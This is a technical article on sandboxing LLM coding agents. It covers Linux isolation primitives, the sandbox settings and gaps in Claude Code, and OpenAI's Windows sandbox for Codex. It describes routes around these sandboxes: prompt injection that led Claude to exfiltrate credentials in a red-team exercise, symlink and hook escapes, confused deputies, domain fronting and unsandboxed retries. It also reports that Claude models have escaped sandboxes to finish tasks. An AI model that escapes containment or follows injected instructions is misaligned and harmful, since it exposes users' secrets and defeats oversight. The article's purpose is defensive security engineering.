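# Sandboxing shell commands, hooks and plugins in LLM agents

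## How an agent's tool call becomes a running process

An LLM agent is a large language model that pursues a goal by using tools in a loop. The model only produces text. A program called the harness reads that text, carries out the action it describes and feeds the result back. For agents that write software, the most useful tool is usually a shell, the program that runs command lines. These commands run on a real machine, often the developer's laptop and under the developer's account. Sandboxing means having the operating system restrict what a command can do, so that a mistake or an attack causes only limited damage. The same problem arises with other programs that the harness starts, namely hooks, which run automatically when some event occurs, and plugins, which add tools.

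*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents the agent loop as a short algorithm. The harness puts the standing instructions and the user's request into a list of messages and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool call (a structured request that names a tool and its arguments), the harness parses it, runs the tool, appends the output to the list and sends the longer list back. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a cap on the number of rounds. The paper compares this arrangement to an operating system, with the model as the untrusted user, the harness as the kernel (the core of the system, which controls access to files, devices and memory), and the tools as system calls (the requests programs make to have the kernel act for them).

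The kernel comparison describes what a harness should do, but it overstates how well protected a harness usually is. Hardware keeps ordinary programs out of a kernel, whereas a harness is usually just another program running under the user's account, with no comparable protection. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that enforced file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that handled untrusted input. These were general-purpose assistants similar to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users extend with third-party add-ons. The researchers excluded coding agents, whose environments they consider more tightly controlled, so the result does not necessarily apply to those agents.

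### From "run the tests" to a stranger's script

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical job for a coding agent as implementing a feature in a large repository, running the tests and opening a pull request. Running the tests is enough to show what happens on the machine.

The model emits a call to the shell tool with a one-line command that runs the project's tests. The harness starts a shell and passes it the command. The shell starts the package manager, the program that fetches and updates the libraries a project depends on. The package manager looks up the command listed under "test" in the project's files and starts it, often through a second shell. The test program then loads the project's code and its libraries and runs them. If a library is missing, the agent will probably install it first, and many package managers let a package run its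 own script during installation.

The model chose one command, but strangers wrote nearly all the code that ran afterwards. This also happened before agents existed. *How we contain Claude across products*, a 2026 engineering post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that developers already install packages from untrusted sources several times a week. With an agent, such commands run while nobody is watching the screen. An attacker may also influence which command the model picks through prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads.

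On Linux, how much the stranger's script can do follows from the two system calls that start a program. The call fork copies the running process, and execve then replaces the program inside the copy with another one. According to the Linux manual page *fork(2)*, the child is an exact duplicate of its parent apart from a list of exceptions, such as its process number. The child remains the same process after execve and keeps most of its attributes. People often describe execve as starting a new process, which Ubuntu's *execve* manual page calls highly misleading.

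The most important attribute is identity. The process keeps its real user ID and group memberships, which the kernel largely uses to decide who may open a file. A test script from an unknown author can therefore open whatever the developer can, including login keys, browser data and every other project on the disk.

Under the POSIX standard, a new program also inherits the environment variables of the process that called it, unless the caller supplies a different environment (*exec(3p)*). These variables are named strings that programs use for settings, and developers often keep passwords and API keys in them.

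A process refers to its open files by number. A child process inherits these numbers, and they stay valid after execve unless the parent has marked them to close. The kernel checks permission when a process opens a file and does not check again at each read, so the child can use an inherited open file even if it could not have opened the file itself.

The test script gets this access by default. Unix permissions separate one user from another, and every program a user starts counts as that user, so a process at the end of the chain can do everything the user can unless an earlier process adds a limit. Child processes inherit limits the same way they inherit rights, which makes it feasible to sandbox a whole process tree.

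### Hooks and plugins

A hook is a command that someone has written into a settings file for the harness to run whenever a given event occurs. A typical hook runs a code formatter after each edit. The model can trigger it by editing a file, but does not write the command. To start plugins, the harness reads its configuration, usually at start-up, and launches the programs listed there. Many are MCP servers, which provide tools to the agent over the Model Context Protocol and keep running in the background. When the model later picks a tool and fills in the arguments, the process already exists and has whatever rights the launcher (the code that started it) gave it.

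The shell tool is the only one of these three execution paths that lets the model choose the command directly. A natural design is therefore to build the sandbox around the shell tool and treat hooks and plugins as software the user has installed. Anthropic does roughly this with local MCP servers in Cowork, its agent for office work. The servers run on the host, meaning the machine and account outside the sandbox, while the code the agent executes runs in a virtual machine.

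Some of the settings files that define hooks sit in the project folder, so if the model or a test script can write to one, it can choose a hook indirectly. If the folder came from somebody else's repository, that person has already chosen the hooks. Anthropic had to fix its coding agent, Claude Code, which ran a hook from a newly copied repository before the user had agreed to trust the folder.

### What counts as escalation

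Privilege escalation here means that a process gains the ability to do something its policy did not allow, so whether an action counts as escalation depends on the policy. If a test script in a sandbox limited to the project folder manages to read the developer's login keys, that is an escalation. On an unsandboxed machine, the same read is not an escalation because the script already had permission to do it.

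A process can break out of its sandbox into the host account. Anthropic describes one such risk in Cowork, where the user picks a folder and the agent sees only that folder. The folder may contain a symbolic link, a file that points to another path. If code checks the path before resolving the link, it will approve a link that sits inside the folder but leads outside it, which gives the agent access to files the user never shared. The fix is to resolve the link first and then check where it leads.

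Getting from an ordinary account to root, the administrator account, generally requires a program that already has root's rights. Unix systems include such programs by design. A file marked set-user-ID runs with its owner's identity, whoever starts it, and for system utilities the owner is often root. The caller still controls much of the program's surroundings, which attackers can exploit. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* lists some of the special cases added in response. The code that loads shared libraries treats certain environment variables differently for these programs. The kernel also bars ordinary processes from changing their apparent root directory, since a caller could otherwise show a set-user-ID program a forged password file.

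A less privileged program can also get around a sandbox without breaking it, by inducing a more privileged program, known as a confused deputy, to use its rights on the first program's behalf. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox, and Anthropic concedes that a persuasive injected prompt, or a tired user clicking "approve", can get that process to run something unconfined. In *Landlock*, the kernel's guide to the sandboxing feature of that name, Salaün (2026) warns that sandbox restrictions can themselves create a confused deputy. If a sandboxed process starts a set-user-ID program, that program runs with elevated rights under limits it was never designed for. When some of its operations unexpectedly fail, it may misuse the rights it still has.

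Anthropic distinguishes risks from outside attackers, from careless or malicious users, and from models that overstep on their own. The company says it has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, apparently trying to be helpful. It also says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around a restriction that nobody thought to write down.

Real cases don't always fit a single category. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, during an internal exercise, tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt included an instruction to read the file holding the employee's cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. An attacker wrote the prompt, a user pasted it, and the model complied. A filter that judges requests by the user's apparent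 intent would have had no reason to block it, because the instruction came from the user. A sandbox that blocked access to the credentials file would have prevented the leak regardless of who was at fault.

This is also why the matter shouldn't be left to the model's training. Anthropic reports that in a benchmark by the testing firm Gray Swan, prompt-injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6% of the time when attackers could adapt over a hundred attempts.

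### The building blocks

Linux has no single sandbox feature. It has several partial ones, and a launcher combines them.

Namespaces give a process a private version of something that the rest of the machine shares. In a new network namespace, a process has no connection to the outside because none of the machine's network interfaces exist there. In a new mount namespace, the launcher can choose which directories the process sees. Creating most kinds of namespace takes administrator rights, which Linux divides into units called capabilities, but any process can ordinarily create a user namespace and hold every capability inside it. An unprivileged launcher therefore creates a user namespace first and uses its capabilities there to create the others. Those capabilities don't extend to the rest of the machine, but they let the process use parts of the kernel that ordinary programs can't reach,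 which exposes any bugs in those parts. Bubblewrap is a small program that builds a sandbox from namespaces, and Anthropic uses it for Claude Code's shell sandbox on Linux.

Landlock leaves a process in the ordinary filesystem but restricts what it can do. The process creates a ruleset listing kinds of action, such as writing to files or creating directories. The kernel refuses every listed action unless a rule permits it, for example by allowing the process to read anything under the system's program directory. Network rules apply to port numbers, so Landlock can limit a program to the port used for web traffic but not to one company's server. A process needs no special rights to restrict itself this way. It can add more restrictions later but never remove them, and any child processes it starts afterwards inherit them.

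Salaün notes that Landlock does not restrict files opened before the sandboxing. It also cannot yet restrict some operations at all, including changing a file's permissions or owner and looking up its size and dates. Protection also varies with the age of the kernel, since control over TCP connections arrived in version 4 of the interface, over UDP in version 10, and over the use of capabilities and namespaces only in version 12. Salaün recommends a best-effort approach in which a program checks the version and drops any restrictions the kernel doesn't support. On a kernel with no Landlock at all, the guide's sample code prints an error and returns as if it had succeeded. That seems right for a document viewer adding a layer of protection to itself, but wrong for an agent that runs unattended because somebody believes it is sandboxed. A launcher for such an agent should probably refuse to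 start if Landlock is missing.

Seccomp filters system calls based on which call a process makes and its raw arguments. It can block a process from mounting disks, but it cannot follow a pointer to read a file name. Launchers therefore tend to pair it with namespaces or Landlock to restrict a process to a particular folder.

An ordinary process must have the no-new-privileges flag set before it can install a seccomp filter or restrict itself with Landlock. Once the flag is set, execve can't give the process privileges it lacked before, so set-user-ID bits have no effect. Children inherit the flag, and nothing can unset it. Without this requirement, an ordinary user could put a filter on a process, start a set-user-ID program owned by root in it, and interfere with that program's system calls, making the program a confused deputy.

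The flag does not prevent every change in privileges. A process that already has the relevant rights can still change its identity through other system calls, and, as the Linux kernel documentation also warns, it can receive open files that another process sends it. The flag also does not stop a process from creating a user namespace and gaining the capabilities that come with it. To address this, Salaün recommends using Landlock to restrict both capabilities and namespaces, since restricting only one leaves a way to reach more of the kernel.

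On macOS, the corresponding mechanism is Seatbelt, which applies a profile of permitted and forbidden operations to a process and its descendants. Anthropic uses it for Claude Code's sandbox on macOS. Windows has its own components for building sandboxes.

The mechanisms described so far are process-level sandboxes. The confined program still makes system calls to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can defeat all of them. A container combines namespaces, resource limits and a separate set of files, but it also shares the host's kernel. gVisor adds a layer between the contained program and the host's kernel. It implements much of a kernel itself, handles the program's system calls and passes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel. A virtual machine provides the most isolation of these options because it runs its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. The hypervisor,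 the software that simulates the hardware, enforces the boundary between the virtual machine and the host.

Anthropic uses gVisor for code that its claude.ai website runs on the company's servers, and virtual machines for Cowork. Stronger isolation caused problems. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so any start-up failure left the user without a working agent, and Anthropic moved the agent loop back out. Corporate customers also found that their security tools could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp all held up, while a network proxy it had written itself failed. This is one vendor's account of its own products, but it is consistent with the standard components having been exposed to attacks for much longer.

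### One launcher, step by step

*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (Su and Wen, 2026) describes a launcher that is small enough to follow from start to finish, though it isn't a shipped product. Su and Wen used it to train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many shell commands and a score rewards the attempts that work. The launcher had to run every command the model produced, sensible or not, and they wanted to isolate those commands without Docker, the usual container software, and without administrator rights.

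1. A text filter rejects the command if it matches patterns for recursive deletion or for a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until the machine stalls.
2. The launcher starts a child process in a new user namespace and a new network namespace. It connects the child's input to an empty source, so that nothing hangs waiting for someone to type.
3. The child sets the no-new-privileges flag on itself.
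4. The child asks the kernel which version of Landlock it supports and installs a ruleset. This permits reading and executing in a fixed list of system directories, and permits those plus writing, creating and removing in the working directory for the task.
5. The child changes into the working directory.
6. The child runs the bash shell, which receives the model's command.

Meanwhile the parent process collects the output and kills the child's whole session when time runs out, after ten seconds in their experiments. Su and Wen state the intended result as four guarantees. Let P be the process with all its descendants, W the working directory, S the system directories and T the time limit. Then

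writes(P) ⊆ W, reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ S, net(P) = ∅, wall(P) ≤ T.

In words: P writes only in W, reads only in W and S, has no network, and runs no longer than T.

The kernel requires some of this order. To create the network namespace, the child needs a capability that it gets from the user namespace. An unprivileged process must set the no-new-privileges flag before it can restrict itself with Landlock.

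Steps 3 to 5 all happen before the shell starts. Landlock restricts only the thread that requests it and that thread's future children, so a launcher cannot start a command unrestricted and apply a ruleset to it from outside afterwards. The launcher cannot restrict itself first either, because the rules are permanent and would also restrict the training program. Unix starts a program by copying the launcher and then replacing the program in the copy with the new one. Steps 3 to 5 take place between these two operations, while the child still runs the launcher's own trusted code.

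Even if the restriction could be applied after the command started, the command could already have opened files, which would stay exempt, or started a helper process that the ruleset would never cover. It could also have sent data over the network that could not be recalled. The shell's own start-up is also a risk, because Su and Wen run bash as a login shell, which executes its profile files before the command. If an earlier command could write to one of those files, it could add code that would run first. If the ruleset were already in force when the shell started, that code would be confined too.

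Restricting the child process early does not remove what it has already inherited. Su and Wen describe no step that clears the environment variables or closes inherited files. This may matter little to them, since there is no network access and the training machine perhaps holds few secrets. A developer using the same method on a laptop that holds API keys would want to add both steps.

The guarantee about writing may also have a gap. Landlock treats emptying a file as a separate right from writing to it, and Salaün strongly recommends handling the two together. The published ruleset lists writing, creating and removing, but not emptying. If the code matches that list, a command could empty files outside the working directory that it could not otherwise alter, provided the user account had permission to change them. Adding that right to the ruleset would fix this on kernels recent enough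 to support it. No version of Landlock yet restricts changes to permissions or ownership. The network guarantee has a similar exception. Programs on the same machine can also communicate through sockets that appear as files, which a network namespace does not block, and Landlock added a right for these only in version 9.

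## Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's permission to change a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic found in its usage data that users approved about 93% of these permission prompts, and that within weeks they were paying less attention to each one.

Most commands a coding agent proposes are probably harmless, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and the 93% approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness. But when users refuse only about one prompt in fourteen, reading each one closely starts to feel pointless, and an attacker needs only one bad command to be approved. Anthropic also found that experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new ones and interrupt the agent mid-task more often. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking each step, which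 helps only if they notice that something has gone wrong.

In October 2025 Anthropic released a sandbox for shell commands. The user sets limits once, the operating system enforces them, and commands can run within those limits without a permission prompt each time. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the post announcing the sandbox, reports 84% fewer permission prompts in the company's internal use. This figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

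The drop in prompts depends on a mode called auto-allow, in which Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without asking. The sandbox is off by default, and since version 2.1.324 auto-allow has been too. Someone who enables only the sandbox on a recent version therefore has its limits but still gets most of the prompts.

### One command inside the sandbox

Suppose a developer on Linux has turned on both the sandbox and auto-allow, and asks Claude to install a project's libraries and run its tests. The model sends a shell command to Claude Code's Bash tool. Claude Code checks the text of the command against the user's permission rules and a list of commands that run outside the sandbox. If the command belongs in the sandbox, Claude Code starts it through bubblewrap, or through Seatbelt on macOS. Every process the command starts inherits the sandbox's limits, including any library's installation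 scripts.

The command can read almost the whole disk but can write only to the workspace, a temporary directory and any other directories the user has added. Su and Wen's research launcher was stricter because it also restricted reading to the task's folder and a list of system directories. The libraries install normally because they go into the workspace. If one of their scripts tries to add a line to the shell start-up file in the developer's home directory, the operating system blocks the write.

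Some files inside the workspace are also off limits, including Claude Code's settings, the configuration for hooks and MCP servers, Git hooks and the folders where code editors keep their settings. Anthropic protects the files that Claude Code loads because a command that could edit them could grant itself permissions or add a hook that later runs outside the sandbox. CVE-2026-25725 was a flaw that let project hooks run outside the sandbox in this way. No setting exempts an individual path, so lifting the protection requires turning off file isolation altogether.

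On Linux, the sandbox protects a file that doesn't exist yet by creating an empty, read-only placeholder at its path. It removes the placeholder when the command finishes. If something kills the session before then, the placeholder stays, and Claude Code can't save settings there until the user deletes it.

On Linux, bubblewrap gives the command its own empty network namespace. Claude Code runs an egress proxy on the same machine but outside the sandbox, and sets environment variables that direct programs to the proxy. A small relay program called socat carries traffic between the sandbox and the proxy. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks all connections except the one to the proxy.

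When the package manager tries to connect to the server that hosts the libraries, the proxy compares the hostname with lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty, so in the ordinary permission mode Claude Code prompts the developer about the first connection. The developer can allow the host for the current session or permanently. The command waits inside the sandbox until the developer answers.

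After a hostname passes this check, the proxy refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses, such as services on the developer's own machine. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to any address an allowed name resolved to. By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't inspect what a program sends. It also relies on the hostname the program gives it, so a program could use domain fronting, which hides the real destination behind an allowed hostname.

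The proxy variables are a convention that programs can ignore. Ignoring them doesn't let a program bypass the proxy, because the sandbox provides no other route out, but it does stop some harmless programs from working. Most database drivers and the plain ssh client ignore the variables and so can't connect even to an allowed host, which gives a developer who needs one a reason to run it outside the sandbox.

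### Why file and network limits need each other

Anthropic argues that a sandbox must restrict both file and network access, because a command with unrestricted access to one can use it to get around the limit on the other.

If a sandbox restricts writing but leaves the network open, a malicious installation script can't damage anything outside the workspace, but it can read the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and send them to an attacker.

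Now suppose the sandbox restricts the network but not files. The script can't contact the stranger's server, so it adds a line to the developer's shell start-up file. The next time the developer opens a terminal, that line runs as an ordinary program with full network access. The script could also edit Claude Code's settings to loosen the limits on the next command. Since version 2.1.216, users have been able to choose this setup by turning off file isolation and keeping the network limits. Anthropic warns about this escalation and advises using the option only for workloads trusted not to attempt it.

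The argument is sound, but the default settings tightly restrict writing files and barely restrict reading them, so the safety of the user's secrets depends almost entirely on the network limits. Under these defaults, a sandboxed command can read the user's SSH keys and send them to any host the user has approved, although Anthropic claimed at launch that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys".

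In the internal exercise with the leaked cloud credentials, a shell command could still have read the credentials file even if the sandbox had been on with its default settings. Trying to send the file would have triggered a prompt about an unfamiliar host, but the employee had already trusted the attacker enough to paste in the instructions and might well have clicked "yes".

### What the sandbox leaves open

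The June 2026 version of Anthropic's product documentation, *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, warns that the sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary" and describes gaps in it. By November 2026, Anthropic had added settings for several of them, as well as options that weaken the sandbox.

In June the sandbox covered commands from the Bash tool and the processes they started. By October Anthropic also listed commands from the PowerShell and Monitor tools. Hooks, local MCP servers and various helper programs run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages also run outside it, but they follow permission rules. On native Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox.

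No sandbox setting extends the limits to hooks or MCP servers. To confine them, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, the open-source package that the shell sandbox is built on. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* states that the shell sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended runs.

The sandbox's `denyRead` setting hides a path from sandboxed commands but doesn't stop the built-in Read tool from opening that path. A permission rule that denies the Read tool access to the path also applies to sandboxed commands, so it is the safer way to restrict access.

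**Credential files.** Sandboxed commands can read login keys and cloud credentials unless someone blocks those paths. In June, the way to do this was to list them under `denyRead`. A later setting, `sandbox.credentials`, can also block files, and it covers environment variables too. Neither denylist includes anything sensitive by default, so each protects only what someone has added to it.

Version 2.1.257 added a broader option, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`. It stops both the built-in file tools and sandboxed commands from reading the home directory and other places where people keep files, except for the working directories and some other locations, such as Git's configuration. This is much closer to an allowlist, but it will probably break some tools, since software for many programming languages is installed under the home directory.

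Sandboxed commands inherit environment variables, including secrets, like any other process. The June documentation described one remedy, the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`, which removes Anthropic and cloud-provider credentials from every subprocess. According to Anthropic, it also turns off auto-allow, so permission prompts return. Users can instead use `sandbox.credentials` to name the variables to remove from sandboxed commands.

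Removing a credential breaks any tool that needs it, so Anthropic offers masking, which gives the command a placeholder instead of the real token. The command includes the placeholder in its requests, and the proxy swaps in the real token only on requests to hosts the user has chosen. To do this the proxy must decrypt the traffic, which requires a setting that is still experimental. A malicious script can't copy a masked token, but it can presumably still do whatever the token permits at those hosts.

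A user can supply a search pattern so that Claude Code masks only the secret part of a file. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default gives a warning and leaves the real file readable. The user can have it block the file instead.

**Missing components.** If bubblewrap or socat isn't installed, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. According to the June documentation, it shows a warning first. Landlock's sample code has the same weakness on old kernels. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to true prevents Claude Code from starting when either component is missing. By November, Anthropic had extended the setting to cases where the components are installed but the sandbox fails to initialise. The session then continues, but Claude Code blocks every sandboxed command.

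On Linux, a seccomp filter stops sandboxed commands from opening Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Without the filter, the sandbox doesn't block those sockets. Anthropic treats the filter as optional, and the start-up failure set by `failIfUnavailable` concerns required components, so Claude Code probably starts without the filter even with that setting on. Users can check for the filter in the `/sandbox` panel.

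**Retrying outside the sandbox.** When the sandbox makes a command fail, Claude may run it again outside. In June, Anthropic said this retry required the user's approval. By October, what happened depended on the permission mode. In auto mode, a second model decides whether to allow the retry, and in the mode that skips permission checks, the retry runs without a prompt.

An existing permission rule can also approve the retry. For example, a user might allow all commands that begin with `curl`, a program for transferring data, assuming the proxy would limit where it connects. The same rule lets Claude rerun a blocked `curl` command outside the sandbox, where the proxy doesn't apply, without prompting the user. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns off the retry.

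**Excluded commands.** Some tools, such as Docker, can't work in the sandbox. Users can list them under `excludedCommands` to run them outside it. A line runs outside the sandbox only if every command in it is on the list and it doesn't redirect output to a file.

An exclusion can still allow more than the user intended. For example, Docker Compose starts containers according to a file in the project folder. If the user excludes Docker Compose from the sandbox, Claude can edit that file inside the sandbox and then have Docker Compose act on it outside. No setting lets an organisation stop its developers from adding their own exclusions. Since version 2.1.282, an organisation has been able to make Claude Code ignore exclusions from a repository, but those in a developer's personal settings still apply.

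**Sandboxes inside containers.** In an ordinary Docker container, bubblewrap doesn't have the rights to set up a fresh `/proc`, the directory where Linux shows information about running processes. The `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting, which is off by default, lets the sandbox use the container's existing `/proc` instead, but this reveals more about other processes. Anthropic says the setting "considerably weakens security" and recommends it only when the container already provides the isolation the user needs.

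Version 2.1.305 added a more dangerous option, `allowNestedUserNamespaces`, for programs such as Chromium that build their own sandboxes from user namespaces. Anthropic warns users not to rely on any of the sandbox's restrictions to stop a malicious command when this option is on. The option is also off by default, and a repository can't turn it on.

### A worked configuration

Anthropic gives a three-line configuration for organisations that want to require the sandbox. It turns the sandbox on, stops Claude Code from starting without it and prevents commands from being retried outside it. The version below adds settings for the other gaps. It assumes a JavaScript project whose libraries come from the public npm registry, and Claude Code 2.1.305 or later. An administrator would deploy it as managed settings, because developers can't override simple on-off values set this way.

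```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories": true
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "autoAllowBashIfSandboxed": true,
    "enableWeakerNestedSandbox": false,
    "allowNestedUserNamespaces": false,
    "credentials": {
      "files": [
        { "path": "~/.aws", "mode": "deny" },
        { "path": "~/.ssh", "mode": "deny" }
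      ],
      "envVars": [
        { "name": "GITHUB_TOKEN", "mode": "deny" },
        { "name": "NPM_TOKEN", "mode": "deny" }
      ]
    },
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"],
      "allowManagedDomainsOnly": true
    }
  }
}
```

Under these settings, a malicious installation script can't read the developer's cloud credentials or SSH keys, and the two named tokens are missing from its environment. It can reach the npm registry through the proxy, which refuses every other host without giving a tired developer a prompt to approve. If the script fails, Claude can't rerun it outside the sandbox. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code doesn't start.

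The two entries under `files` keep developers from switching off file isolation locally, because when managed settings deny access to a credential file in this way, only managed settings can switch that isolation off. This makes the entries useful even though the first setting already blocks most of the home directory.

Forbidding retries also puts Claude Code into a state that Anthropic calls admin-required, in which it ignores repository settings that would loosen the sandbox. A stranger's project therefore can't add its own exclusions or writable folders.

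Auto-allow is on because the rest of the configuration makes it reasonable. An organisation that wants to keep the prompts can set it to false without changing what sandboxed commands can access.

Secrets in environment variables that the list doesn't name still reach every command. A script could also try to send data out through the registry, since the proxy checks only the destination, not the contents. Hooks and local MCP servers still run with the developer's full access, so an organisation worried about those would have to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

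Exclusions are probably the weakest point in practice. Developers need Docker, direct database connections and Git over SSH, but the configuration blocks them. The quickest fix is for developers to add an exclusion to their personal settings, and the administrator has no setting to prevent this.

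## OpenAI's Windows sandbox for Codex

Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox on native Windows, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, once did too. David Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, describes how the company added one. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users could either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or let Codex run everything without asking.

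OpenAI wanted Codex to behave on Windows as it already did on macOS and Linux. A command should be able to read almost any file but write only in the workspace, and it should have no internet access unless the user allows it. The same limits should apply to every process the command starts. Wiesen found no single Windows feature that could enforce all of these limits.

### Three features that didn't fit

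AppContainer is Windows' native sandbox for apps. It gives an app almost no access beyond what the app has declared it needs, and the operating system enforces the limits. OpenAI rejected it because Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever other programs the model picks, so nobody can list in advance what access it will need.

Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh Windows desktop. It can run far more software than AppContainer and provides stronger isolation. But Codex has to work on the developer's actual project with the developer's own tools, and OpenAI would have had to set up each new desktop and build a connection between it and the host. Windows Sandbox is also unavailable on Windows Home.

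Integrity labels sort files and processes into levels of trust, such as low, medium and high. A process can't write to a file with a higher label, even if the file's ordinary permissions would allow it. OpenAI could have run commands at low integrity and relabelled the workspace as low without administrator rights. But this would have let every low-integrity process on the machine write to the developer's source code, not just the ones Codex started. Programs often run at low integrity because they are exposed to attack, as parts of some web browsers are.

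### An identity just for writing

OpenAI therefore needed a permission that applied only to its own sandbox, and built one from security identifiers (SIDs). Windows gives a SID to every user, group and login session. Each file has an access control list that specifies which SIDs may read, write or execute it. A program can also create a synthetic SID, which belongs to no real user or group, and add it to these lists. OpenAI created one called `sandbox-write`.

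Windows records a running process's identity and privileges in an object called a process token. One variety, the write-restricted token, makes Windows perform a second check on every write. If U is the user and R is the token's list of restricted SIDs, a process can write to a file f only if

allowed(U, f) and allowed(s, f) for at least one s in R.

For Codex, R contains `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone, a built-in group that covers all users. Before running commands, Codex gives the `sandbox-write` SID permission to write, execute and delete in the working directory and any other folders the user has listed. It then denies that SID write access to the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders inside the workspace.

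Suppose a test script tries to change a source file in the project. Both the developer and `sandbox-write` have write access to the file, so the change succeeds. If the script then tries to edit a start-up file in the developer's home directory, Windows refuses because the developer has write access there but nothing in R does. Windows also refuses if the script tries to add a Git hook under `.git` or change the project's Codex settings, which can include hooks, under `.codex`.

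A folder that the Everyone group can write to passes the second check even when it is outside the workspace. Codex warns about such folders, and OpenAI's *Windows* documentation advises users to remove the permission where they can. The sandbox therefore depends partly on permissions that other software may have set years ago.

The restricted token doesn't add a check on reading, so commands could still read whatever the developer could. Changing access control lists also takes time in a large workspace and alters the permissions on the developer's real files, though only for a SID that no other program uses. When the policy changes, Codex may have to update the lists again on Windows, whereas on macOS it can generate a new Seatbelt profile.

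### A network block that programs could ignore

OpenAI wanted its first prototype to work without elevation (asking for administrator rights). This ruled out Windows Firewall, since installing firewall rules generally requires those rights. OpenAI instead designed the prototype to make common network tools fail, so that the user would have to approve anything that needed the internet.

The prototype set the usual proxy variables to a dead address on the developer's own machine, so programs that used them couldn't connect. Other variables did the same to Git's web connections and made Git over SSH fail immediately. The prototype also put a folder of stub programs at the front of `PATH`, the list of folders that Windows searches for a program, so a command that called `ssh` or `scp` by name ran a stub instead.

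These measures were only advisory, because a program could ignore the variables, call the real `ssh` by its full path or open a connection itself. Malicious code would do this deliberately, and some harmless programs would do it because they had their own networking code. Claude Code's sandbox also relies on proxy variables, but the operating system blocks every other route to the network, which it did not do in OpenAI's prototype.

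Wiesen considers the drawbacks of the file limits unavoidable in a sandbox flexible enough for a coding agent, but he judged the network block too weak to keep. The safety of the developer's secrets depended mainly on blocking network access, as it does with Claude Code's defaults.

### Why the firewall needed a separate user

Administrator rights alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because no firewall rule could single out the prototype's commands. A Windows firewall rule can match a token's principal, the user the process runs as, but not the extra SIDs in the token's restricted list, so it couldn't block processes based on the `sandbox-write` SID.

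In the prototype, commands ran as the developer, so a firewall rule based on the user would also have blocked the developer's browser. A rule based on the program didn't work either, because blocking `codex.exe` wouldn't block the copies of Git or Python that it started, and blocking `python.exe` would also block the developer's own Python programs. Rules based on ports or addresses were unsuitable because OpenAI wanted to block all outgoing traffic from one group of processes without closing a port for the whole machine.

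A network rule must be tied to an identity that the component enforcing it can recognise. The synthetic SID worked for files because Windows checks for it in each file's access control list, but the firewall couldn't use it. Linux avoids this problem by putting the command in its own network namespace, and macOS by attaching a Seatbelt profile to the process. On Windows, OpenAI dropped its rule against elevation and ran the commands as a different user.

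The redesign, which Wiesen calls the elevated sandbox, creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. The firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from the first but not from the second. Commands under either account still run with a write-restricted token that lists the same kinds of SID, so Codex can give a command network access without removing the limits on where it can write.

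### Setup and the command runner

A separate setup program asks for administrator approval. It creates the accounts and the synthetic SID, and adds the firewall rules or checks that the existing ones are correct. Vaughan (2026) adds in *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* that the setup program grants write access to the working directory. Codex itself runs as an ordinary program, so the harness that handles the model's output doesn't need administrator rights.

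The setup program encrypts the new accounts' credentials and stores them where the sandbox accounts can't read them. A command that obtained the online account's password could presumably start a process under that account and avoid the firewall.

Windows normally stops one user from reading another's profile folder, so the new accounts couldn't read many of the files that development tools need. Setup therefore gives the accounts read access to the developer's profile, the Windows folder and the usual program folders. This can take a while, so it runs in the background. If a command still can't read a folder, the user can grant read access to it for the rest of the session.

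Wiesen says the sandbox is supposed to have the same read access as the real user. OpenAI chose this for compatibility, though separate accounts could have kept commands away from the developer's personal files. Commands can probably still read many of the developer's secrets unless setup leaves out sensitive subfolders, which Wiesen doesn't mention. The firewall therefore has to stop commands from sending those secrets out.

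Starting a command under another account caused a further problem. Codex could create a restricted token for the sandbox user, but Windows didn't reliably let it launch a process with that token from the developer's account. OpenAI added a small program, the command runner, to do this from the sandbox user's side:

1. Codex starts the runner as the sandbox user, without a restricted token.
2. The runner opens its own token and finds the SID of its login session.
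3. It uses these to create the write-restricted token.
4. It starts the requested command under the restricted token.

The Windows runner starts the command as a new process that is restricted from the beginning, whereas Su and Wen's Linux launcher restricted a copy of itself that then became the shell.

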